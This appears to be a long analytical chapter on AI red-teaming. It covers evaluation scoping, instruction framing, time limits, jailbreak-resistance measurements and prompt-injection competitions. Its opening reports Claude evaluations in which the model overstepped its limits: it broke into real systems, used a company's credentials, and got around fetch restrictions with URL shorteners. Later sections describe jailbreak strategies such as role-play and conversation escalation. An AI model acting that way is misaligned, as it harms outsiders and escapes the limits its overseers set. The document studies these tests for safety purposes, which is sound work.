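The four Claude break-ins happened because a restriction failed. The outside partner that built all four evaluations had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left Claude connected to the open internet. Fortune (2026) reported that in one incident, a software package was live for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them. In another incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before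 breaking into one company's application. None of the affected organisations had noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test that asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests, but no longer is.

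Anthropic's October 2026 report described milder behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company stopped live web access in its internal evaluations.

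The ban protects website owners from becoming part of an experiment without their knowledge. It also hides some of what Anthropic had just discovered. If AISI's 43 runs had taken place without internet access, none would have affected outsiders, even though the model would have been just as inclined to affect them.

Testers could build imitation websites instead, but these would contain only what the testers thought to include. If they had left out a working URL shortener, for example, they would not have learned that Claude could use one to get around a limit. A model may also behave differently once it decides that a target is real. The research model that scanned 9,000 targets stopped after concluding that the system it had broken into was not part of the exercise. In a fully simulated evaluation, it would have had no reason to stop, so the testers would not have learned that it could.

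Testers can still count the attempts that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets online. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers then know that the model tried to get out, but not what it would have done next.

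*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI programmers, gives more detail about the ban. It covers all internal evaluations and lasts until Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures work. Anthropic also thought that some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But real users give vague tasks every day, and the incidents Anthropic described in detail came from routine work such as searching the web and filling in forms. Clearer tasks would make evaluations safer for outsiders but less like the conditions in which people use Claude.

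The ban seems reasonable, since the website owners had no say in the tests and Anthropic can recover part of the lost information from imitation sites and blocked attempts. Until the ban ends, though, readers should expect internal evaluations to show no incidents on real websites, whether or not the model has improved.

### Who sets the scope

Restrictions that protect outsiders can be hard to tell apart from restrictions that protect the client from bad news. Michel (2017), a professional penetration tester at Coalfire Labs, argued in *The Validity of Penetration Tests* that compliance rules and market pressure encourage the second kind.

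Many companies pay for a penetration test because they need a certificate. Companies must go through FedRAMP, a federal security programme, to sell cloud services to the US government, and the programme opened up a market that Michel put at $80 billion. Under PCI DSS, the standard for companies that handle card payments, the company hires an assessor, the two of them determine the scope, and penetration testers then work within it. Michel wrote that FedRAMP was similar. The company therefore chooses and pays the person who helps decide where the testers may look. If it cares about the certificate but not security, it will want the scope to be as narrow as the rules allow, since testers are less likely to find a problem in a smaller target.

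In the most extreme case Michel described, the security test of an entire cloud service covered only two IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on a network. Other scopes left out the systems that controlled who could log in, or prohibited basic methods. Providers still got their accreditation. According to Michel, testers often tell stories of companies that passed a compliance test and could not understand how later testers with a wider scope broke into the same system.

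Michel's evidence is professional experience, with no count of how often any of this happens. Michel's employer also sold penetration tests, so it stood to gain from wider ones. Some scopes are narrow for innocent reasons. Michel accepted that the assessor or the company may not understand what systems the company has, or may realise only after the test that the scope was wrong. However, the conflict of interest exists whether or not a company acts on it.

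For comparison, Michel described how the US Air Force checks the technicians who calibrate its measuring equipment. Independent assessors recheck 5% of the technicians' work, and a laboratory that falls short loses its certification and has its past work audited again. Michel knew of no information-security scheme with equivalent standards.

AI developers have at least as much control as Michel's clients. OpenAI chooses which version its outside testers receive and generally which areas they examine first, and Feffer and colleagues found no standard for what a developer must disclose afterwards. A developer facing a release deadline may well prefer to test one model for a few harms rather than allow an open-ended test of the whole product. It may also have good reasons for the narrower test, such as a shortage of experts, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to the choice.

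The Pentagon has an independent office, DOT&E, to resist this sort of pressure. It approves test plans for the weapons it oversees and can reject them, so a programme office can't simply choose an easy test. But Military Times (2026) reported that the number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, been cancelled or been merged with others, and some because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight.

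Staff cuts since May 2025 have also limited how deeply and widely the office can examine the programmes that remain, according to GAO (2026). DOT&E officers told GAO they were worried that the armed services could use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons, to avoid some testing requirements. GAO did not report that any service had done so.

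## How written instructions steer the search

Two testers with identical permissions may look in different places if their instructions differ. When Anthropic had crowdworkers attack an early version of Claude, it asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested topics such as cultural stereotypes and how to rob a bank. The crowdworkers were free to ask about nerve gas instead, but someone paid by the task may well start with the suggestions. Everyone on a team usually gets the same instructions, so hiring more testers won't necessarily correct the bias, just as it doesn't when they all use the same tool.

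### Thirteen ways in which instructions differ

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed the instructions for 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, in which a model writes the attacks. Feffer was also first author of the earlier comparison of six exercises. The 228 sets of instructions varied along thirteen dimensions.

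| Dimension | Range in practice |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Anything harmful, to one named area such as medicine |
| Length | One line, to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, to complete worked attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, to a list of categories with criteria for each |
| Expertise | No requirement, to licensed professionals |
| Target | A simple chatbot, to an AI agent already in use |
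| Conduct | A list of forbidden actions, to an order to ignore ethics |
| Role | Writing attacks only, to separate roles for attacking, judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no verdict afterwards, to a score after every attempt |
| Format of results | Free-form, to a fixed template |
| Limits on resources | Thirty minutes to two weeks, sometimes with a cap on queries |
| Timing | Everyone together at an event, to each tester working alone |
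| Incentives | Fixed pay or prizes, to an appeal to help make AI safe |

Some of these features, such as pay, depend more on how an organiser runs the exercise than on how the instructions are worded. In their written instructions, organisers often forbid human testers from taking certain actions, but they often tell attacking models that no ethical limits apply, because the models might otherwise refuse the task. Two exercises on the same harm in the same system may share almost none of these features.

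### An experiment with 45 sets of instructions

To measure how much instructions matter, Feffer and colleagues started with five real sets written for people. Anthropic wrote one for its crowdworkers, and Lin's ten professionals received another before they attacked the university network. The other three came from a Meta project on offensive language, a Korean study of stereotypes, and a competition in attacking AI agents that the researchers credit to the UK AI Security Institute.

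The language model GLM-4.7-Flash rewrote each of five instruction templates to target each of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. The kinds were physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to autonomy, meaning people's control over their own decisions, identity and work. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only physical harm, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed also emphasized instructions for making the poison ricin.

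The same model then followed each set of instructions to write 100 attack prompts. It improved them with PAIR, a method in which the attacking model sends a prompt, receives the reply and a score, and rewrites the prompt. It used all 45 sets against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated every reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success. The attacker, the method and the judge stayed the same. Technical failures made some replies unusable, leaving 20,812 for the analysis.

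| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Least detail about the harm | 18.3% |
| Medium detail | 16.1% |
| Most detail | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The averages for detail hide opposite effects across types of harm and across targets. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm, from 14.6% to 13.1% and then 12.5%, and for autonomy, from 19.2% to 18.9% and then 15.3%. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest target, succeeded 14% of the time when the instructions mentioned only physical harm, and 5% of the time when they specified loss of life, whether or not they also named ricin. On Mistral-Small,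 more detail about physical harm raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.7%. GLM-5.2 can presumably recognise a request for a deadly poison more easily than a vaguer request that leads to something dangerous. A company that tested GLM-5.2 only for deadly harms would therefore get a more reassuring result than one that tested it for physical harm in general.

These patterns are harder to interpret because the instructions also changed subject as they became more detailed. The medium-detail version for autonomy harm was about copyright, and the most detailed one called for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. Success might have fallen because the request was narrower, or because the targets were better at refusing to reproduce novels than at respecting people's decisions.

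Short and long instructions both did better than medium ones, and short ones did better than long ones once the researchers adjusted for other differences. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, while long ones give it material for a cover story. Medium instructions may restrict it without giving it enough help. This explanation is a guess that fits the results, supported by a few examples.

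Instructions also influenced what the attacks were about. In one pair of examples, the target, the level of detail and the kind of harm (self-harm) were the same. The instructions adapted from the university network test led to a prompt that cast the chatbot as a forum moderator searching for distressed members. Anthropic's led to one that cast it as a therapist facing a client who felt worthless. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it can't show how common such differences were. But a flaw in how the chatbot talks to a suicidal person would be much easier to find with the therapist prompt.

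### How large the effect was

Feffer and colleagues also compared the effect of changing the kind of harm with that of changing the target model. They expressed both in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A 17% success rate, for example, means odds of 17 to 83.

A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by an estimated 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. "Typical" here means one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. If the success rate started at 17%, the change of harm would raise it to about 20%, and the change of model to about 21%. Someone who saw only that testers succeeded 17% of the time against one model and 20% against another could easily think the second was less safe, even if the testers had only asked it about a different kind of harm.

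The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model partly because the five targets were about equally easy to attack. When the researchers added a sixth, a leading commercial model they did not name, it resisted attacks much better than the rest. Including it raises the factor implied by their estimate of the variation between targets from 1.31 to about 5.7, so the two effects are similar only among the original five.

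The 1.24 also partly reflects the models themselves, not just the wording of the instructions. If developers have worked harder to block weapons recipes than harmful advice about relationships, success rates will differ between kinds of harm however well anyone writes the instructions. The instructions determine which part of this difference a reader sees.

### Which conclusions hold up

The results for worked examples and definitions are the least certain, because the researchers didn't assign these features at random. Each template either had examples or didn't, and the rewriting left that unchanged. The comparison of 21.7% with 14.4% is therefore between two templates with examples and three without, and the two groups also differed in many other ways.

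One of the three was the set for the university network test, which was a poor fit for a chatbot. When GLM-4.7-Flash adapted it to physical harm, the starting prompts included a request to check whether a roof hatch would open without a key. A chatbot can hardly give a dangerous answer to that, but the failure still counts against instructions without examples. Comparisons of definitions and length have the same problem, since only two templates had definitions and the originals ranged from 73 to 373 words.

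When the researchers repeated the experiment with a version of the commercial model as the attacker, they again found higher success with examples and lower success with definitions. But the evidence for both effects became weak when their analysis allowed for other differences between the templates. With only five templates, it is very hard to separate the effect of examples from that of whatever else the templates contained.

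Relying on a single judge adds more uncertainty. Gemini judged a reply harmful when GLM-5.2, as the attacker had asked, used Red Bull's name and logo to fill in a form for a new energy drink. It also judged a story harmful because it described in technical detail how to extract ricin. Each reply adds one success to the total. Another judge might not have counted the energy drink form as harmful, which would have lowered the success rate for copyright attacks but not for poisons.

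The attackers were also models, and people may react differently to the same text. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger refusals. Human testers have no safety training that would make them refuse, and a definition might help them recognise a harmful answer. It would be a mistake to delete the definitions from their instructions because of this experiment.

The conclusions about the kind of harm and the level of detail are more secure, at least for automated red-teaming. The researchers set both deliberately, crossed them with every template, and found that the level of detail still mattered with the stronger attacker. No level was best for every harm and target, so the experiment doesn't show how to write good instructions in general. It shows that two attack success rates aren't comparable if the instructions differed, which is a good reason to publish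 the instructions with the results.

An attacker can also have a high success rate but poor coverage. If worked examples lead it to repeat one trick, its success rate may rise while the number of different flaws it finds falls. The experiment measured only the success rate.

### Assigning topics to testers

Testers without specific instructions may concentrate on whatever is familiar or easy to break. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in *STAR*, at Google DeepMind, by giving each tester a randomly generated assignment.

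In January 2024, 225 people tested an unnamed proprietary chatbot in 8,360 conversations. A program filled in a template of instructions for each conversation. The instructions named a rule for the tester to make the chatbot break, said how aggressive to be, and described a situation to imitate, such as looking up information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also named a group defined by race, gender or both. The testers chose the topic themselves.

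The attacks were spread fairly evenly over the demographic groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the researchers couldn't recruit enough participants from these groups. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. An exercise with only a handful of conversations about each combination of race and gender would have had little chance of detecting this difference.

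Assigning topics did not broaden the search overall. Weidinger and colleagues compared their STAR conversations with two older collections from exercises with more open instructions, one from Anthropic and one from the 2023 DEF CON event. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each and had a program sort them into 20 groups by subject. The three largest groups held 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. STAR's largest groups were about gender bias, racism and medicine, as its designers intended. The open exercises produced groups that nobody had specifically asked for, such as attempts to extract passwords at DEF CON.

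The comparison is rough, since the three collections differed in who the testers were, which models they attacked and why. But it suggests that open instructions don't guarantee a broad search, and that assigned topics mainly let the organiser control where testers look.

How well that control works depends on the list of topics. The researchers also looked at conversations that ordinary users had flagged because the chatbot did something undesirable. About 30% of these were mainly about advice and recommendations, compared with 1% of the STAR conversations. Another 13% were about software or image analysis, which none of the STAR conversations were about. The comparison shows that a carefully designed set of assignments can differ greatly from what goes wrong in everyday use. It doesn't prove that STAR missed serious harms, because many of the flagged replies may have been merely unhelpful.

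Instructions can also burden testers. Weidinger and colleagues used at most five per conversation because people can only keep track of so many. They warned that such constraints might make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggested treating the instructions as starting points in that case. A chemist assigned to test for medical misinformation should probably be allowed to follow up on anything else that looks strange in an answer.

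### What human testers do with hints

In more recent studies, researchers have observed people using instructions but haven't compared different versions. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the Korean study that supplied one of the five templates. Twenty students and graduates of regional universities, whom many Koreans look down on, each had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to express that prejudice. They could consult a card with six attack strategies. The researchers used examples from unrelated subjects on the card to avoid pushing participants towards particular attacks.

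Most participants kept the card open throughout. Of their 82 attacks, 37 used its role-play strategy, in which the tester gives the chatbot a prejudiced character, such as a job interviewer who mocks a candidate's dialect. These attacks succeeded 70% of the time. Participants also developed a strategy that wasn't on the card, which the researchers called intensifying the conversation. It succeeded every time. One person ignored the card and looked up academic papers on getting past a model's safeguards.

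Nobody can tell whether the card drew people towards role-play and away from something better, because there was no group that worked without it. Role-play is a well-known trick, so some might have tried it anyway. Participants wanted more specific help, including prompts that had worked for others. Such help might well have raised their success rate, but it could also have made their attacks more alike.

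Whether testers write in the first or third person may also affect what they try. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave 11 industry practitioners a tool that rewrites attack prompts to suit a character the tester has described. Practitioners who described the character in the first person were more reluctant to escalate to harmful content than those who used the third person. The tool's suggestions also led people to try attacks they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Because the study relied on 11 people talking through their work as they went, these findings are ideas to test in a larger experiment.

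Feffer and colleagues hope their simulations will lead to such experiments on people, and don't regard the simulations as a substitute. For now, the closest evidence is the code-review experiment, in which mentioning security helped people a lot and adding a checklist made no significant further difference. If AI testers are similar, whether the instructions name a kind of harm may matter more than how thoroughly they describe it.

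## What a time limit cuts off

Instructions influence where testers look first, and the deadline limits how much else they can examine. Many exercises are time-boxed, meaning they end after a fixed number of hours or days, whatever the testers have found. In a short test, testers find mostly the flaws that are easy to find, rather than a random sample of those they would find in a longer one.

### The discovery curve

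Suppose testers find flaw i at a constant rate of λ_i per hour. If λ_i is 0.2, the flaw takes five hours to find on average. The chance that the testers still haven't found it after t hours is e^(−λ_i t), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the chances of having found each flaw gives the expected number of findings by hour t:

E(t) = Σ(1 − e^(−λ_i t))

A hypothetical chatbot has 30 flaws. Ten are easy to find (λ = 0.2 per hour) and twenty are hard (λ = 0.005 per hour), so each hard flaw takes 200 hours to find on average.

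| Hours of testing | Easy flaws found (of 10) | Hard flaws found (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 11.7 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 17.9 |
| 400 | 10.0 | 17.3 | 27.3 |

In this model, a ten-hour test finds 86% of the easy flaws and 5% of the hard ones. Weapons testers who had only days or weeks behaved much as the model predicts, since they looked for the easiest way in.

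The curve looks flat long before the search is complete. The testers find about two flaws in the first hour, but only one every 12 hours by hour 40. At that point 16 of the 30 flaws remain, and it would take 460 hours to find 90% of the hard ones. The client could easily decide from the slow pace that the testers have nearly finished.

After hour 40, the testers have a 52% chance of finding nothing in their next eight-hour day. If the chatbot had only the ten easy flaws, that chance would be almost 100%. A day without findings is weak evidence that few flaws are left, because it is only about twice as likely when none are left as when more than half remain. A hundred hours without a finding would practically rule out twenty flaws of this difficulty. But if the twenty hard flaws took 5,000 hours each, the testers would have a 67% chance of finding none of them in a hundred hours.

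Among Lin's ten professionals, active time wasn't linked to success. This is consistent with the curve, which describes what the same people would find if they carried on.

The constant rate is a simplification, because testers learn as they go and also get tired. It is especially misleading for a campaign, in which each step builds on the last. Suppose an attack has two steps that each take a tester 20 hours on average. One tester has a 9% chance of completing both within ten hours, compared with 22% for a one-step attack with the same 40-hour average.

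Splitting the hours between people makes this worse. One tester with 40 hours has a 59% chance of completing the two-step attack. If ten testers work separately for four hours each, the chance that any of them completes it is only 16%. The total hours are therefore hard to interpret unless you know how many people shared them.

### Anthropic's classifier trials

Anthropic has published results from several exercises that lasted thousands of hours. Testers attacked a set of constitutional classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block forbidden content. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The testers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field.

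Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first programme in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part over two months. The testers had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Anthropic usually describes the effort as "over 3,000 hours", the low end of an estimate that ran from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, with 4,720 in the middle. The researchers based the estimate on usage logs and the testers' own reports of their hours, which they warned may be too high.

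None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. One seemed to at first, but its writer had benefited from a software error that let testers read up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues blamed the surrounding software, not the classifier, but an attacker could have benefited from the error either way.

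In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get past its classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page announcing the method, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day trial would have missed the four participants who did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

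The first programme and the public trial tested different systems, so the public's discovery of a jailbreak does not show that the first programme missed it. The first programme's prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The updated system that Anthropic announced with the public trial raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Nobody knows whether the prototype had a universal jailbreak that another two months would have revealed.

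Extra time may not be the only reason for the late successes either. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, which may have made some people try harder. The public could also use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while testers in the first programme mostly got one round of feedback and one retry.

#### Later versions

Anthropic kept testing and changing its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and the universal jailbreaks in the paper's table got such answers to all eight.

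| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk attacks | High-risk attacks per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 27 hours on average for a universal one |
| Reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Cheap check first, expensive check if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 hours on average for a high-risk one |
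| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk one |

Testers needed tens of hours for these attacks. Participants in the 2025 public trial averaged about 11 hours each, so a typical participant may have stopped long before a serious attack would have worked. The attack times are also averages for only the testers who succeeded. They leave out someone who gave up after 60 hours, for example, so they probably understate how long an attack takes.

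Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk attack. Cunningham and colleagues describe this version as the most robust of the four, but the numbers are too small to be sure. If it were as vulnerable per attempt as the third version, testers would still have found at most one high-risk attack 48% of the time. Even at the earliest design's rate, they would have done so about 12% of the time. The division of hours among testers also matters. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours. If 174 people had contributed ten hours each, none would have reached that point, while 17 people with about 100 hours each would all have passed it.

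The third version is the clearest example of a programme missing something. The paid testers made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some for this version, using substantial effort and automated tools. They don't say how many hours the experts spent, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from time and how much from skill or tools.

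### Expert hours to defeat safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested, so it also measures how long the jailbreaks take to find. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The newest figures are in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety reports OpenAI published with those models.

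| System tested by AISI | Kind of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed leading system, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

These figures measure how long an expert worked before finding one attack that made the model comply with a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

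The two biological figures also come from different kinds of work. The expert in the ten-minute test found and used a publicly known weakness, while the expert in the seven-hour test had to develop something new. Part of the improvement therefore came from the second system's developer dealing with what was already public. That is valuable, but it doesn't show that the system was 40 times harder to attack in every other way.

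A single time is also a noisy measurement. If experts find jailbreaks at a constant rate, one result of seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere between about 2 and 280 hours (95% confidence interval). The jump from ten minutes to seven hours is unlikely to be luck, because two equally resistant systems would produce a gap that big in that direction only about 2% of the time. The difference between six hours and seven is too small to be meaningful, and one figure is for hacking while the other is for biology.

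#### What happens after a fix

The time it takes to find the first jailbreak doesn't show how many a system has. Suppose experts need seven hours on average. The system may have one jailbreak that takes an average of seven hours to find, or twenty that take an average of 140 hours each. If the developer fixes the one they found, none are left in the first case, but in the second, experts would find another in an average of 7.4 hours.

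GPT-5.6 looks more like the second system, at least for cyber misuse. Over several rounds, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, including some that let the model carry out long hacking tasks. OpenAI worked to block the specific ones AISI had reported before the launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. A developer that wants to show progress should therefore report the time to the next jailbreak after each fix, since the number of jailbreaks it has fixed is weak evidence of how many are left.

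#### One model can have several figures

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI explains that developers often build extra safeguards against one kind of misuse, and the same model can be much easier to jailbreak for others. A company that advertised the five hours without saying that they apply to biology would badly mislead people about its model. Davies also reports that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

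The result can also depend on what the testers are allowed to see. For GPT-5.6, AISI had the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback from the classifiers. Real attackers have none of these. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a factor of a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, or for Claude Fable 5.

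FAR.AI's results and AISI's success within hours could both be right, because AISI had inside information and was attacking safeguards that OpenAI later improved. FAR.AI published its results 20 days after the GPT-5.6 system card. Someone who read only one of the two accounts would have a very different idea of how secure GPT-5.6 was from someone who read only the other.

### Time for outside testers before a release

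OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations access to GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, and published the model's system card 36 days later, on July 9. It described the safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release, and reported that it had dealt with all the findings from the four organisations before launch. The system card doesn't give the number of testers or the hours they worked, so more than a month of testing could mean two people working on Fridays or fifty working full-time.

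OpenAI argues that these testers get more out of the time than newcomers would. They had worked on many earlier launches, so they already knew OpenAI's policies and safeguards, and they had inside information similar to AISI's. That knowledge saves time, as inside information did for the weapons testers. But returning testers may also reuse the methods that worked last time and miss the same things again.

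OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. The best attack they found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Yet AISI's testers often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Hours of computing aren't a substitute for hours of expert work, so adding the two together would make no sense.

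#### Checking the repairs

Testers need time to check fixes as well as find flaws. After AISI found its six-hour jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. The version it then gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

OpenAI also had evidence from separate campaigns by outside testers, in which the final configuration blocked every high-severity cyber jailbreak that OpenAI had verified. That is reassuring, but repeating old attacks doesn't show how long a new one would take. The system card's account of these campaigns doesn't include their length.

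Schedule pressure is unlikely to ease while developers release models so often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, eight weeks after publishing the GPT-5.6 system card. An outside team that wanted three months with GPT-5.6 before its release would still have been testing it when its successor came out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI bases this on offline tests and jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders, and it also checked that attacks from earlier rounds no longer worked. The overview gives no expert-hours figure to compare with AISI's earlier ones.

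Testing after release can make up for some of this, and OpenAI continued both automated and outside testing of GPT-5.6 after its launch. Testers then keep finding flaws while the public is already using the system. This is reasonable for a flaw that makes a chatbot rude, but much harder to defend for one that helps somebody make a weapon, because the developer can't take back instructions the chatbot has already given.

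### When a number of hours measures resistance

Every test has to end, and one with a deadline can still produce a useful result. "Experts failed for 100 hours" is more informative than "experts found no jailbreak". OpenAI accepts that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. AISI says that even imperfect safeguards can delay misuse, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

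To interpret the number of hours a jailbreak took, readers also need to know how skilled the testers were. AISI's experts needed seven hours for the jailbreak, and AISI expected a novice to need far longer. Seven hours would have been a much worse result for the developer if the testers had been novices.

The conditions also have to resemble a real attack, or at least differ from it in known ways. AISI's inside information probably made its times shorter than an outsider's. The automatic grader in Anthropic's public trial probably shortened times too, since a real attacker might have to follow the model's instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged throughout that week. In normal use, it could have fixed weaknesses as it noticed them and investigated people who kept triggering the classifiers. Someone who has to keep opening new accounts will make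 fewer attempts per hour than a tester with permission to attack.

All of these differences make the test easier than a real attack, so the number of hours is a cautious estimate for a single outsider with the same skill. The estimate is much less useful when attackers share what they find. One person may need seven hours to develop a universal jailbreak, but if that person posts it online for a thousand others, the work averages about 25 seconds per person. AISI's ten-minute result shows how little time an expert needs once a weakness is public. Later users' success depends on how quickly the developer notices the jailbreak and blocks it. The developer of an open-weight model can't block it, because people already have their own copies.

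Attackers with months to spare are a problem even if they don't share what they find. Suppose a jailbreak takes an expert 100 hours on average, which would be excellent by current standards. Five experts working full-time put in 200 hours a week, so if they find jailbreaks at a constant rate, they have an 86% chance of finding one in the first week. A criminal who wants quick money may well give up and try another model, but a government with a weapons programme would probably be willing to spend the week.

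## How tester skill changes what AI red teams find

A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours may take a beginner weeks, or the beginner may never find it. Several abilities contribute to this difference. Testers need to know how models fail, so they can guess which requests might get past a model's training. They need to know enough about the harmful subject to tell a dangerous answer from a wrong one, since a fluent recipe for a poison may be chemically wrong. They need the patience to continue after a hundred refusals. Some flaws are visible only to people who speak a particular language or know a particular community.

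There is plenty of evidence about persistence and knowledge of models, and much less about subject knowledge and background.

### A few people account for most of the successes

Public competitions have collected far more attacks than the 38,961 that Anthropic's crowdworkers made against an early Claude. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held one in March and April 2025 with sponsors including AISI. It offered $171,800 in prizes for making AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants got all 22 models to break their rules in every kind of scenario they tried.

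Later that year, Gray Swan and AISI held a competition in indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August.

A third large collection comes from Crucible, a free website of hacking puzzles run by the company Dreadnode. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of attempts on its 30 language-model puzzles.

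| | Crucible, 2024–25 | Agent competition, early 2025 | Prompt-injection competition, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,674 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 214,271 | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | 4,214 | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The organisers of the early 2025 competition reported a success rate of 12.7%, but they calculated it per user session, and one session can include many attempts.

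In the prompt-injection competition, the top 50 of the 464 participants made about 88% of both the attempts and the successful attacks. They averaged about 150 successes each, compared with 2.5 for the other 414. A random team of five participants would have had a 56% chance of including none of the top 50.

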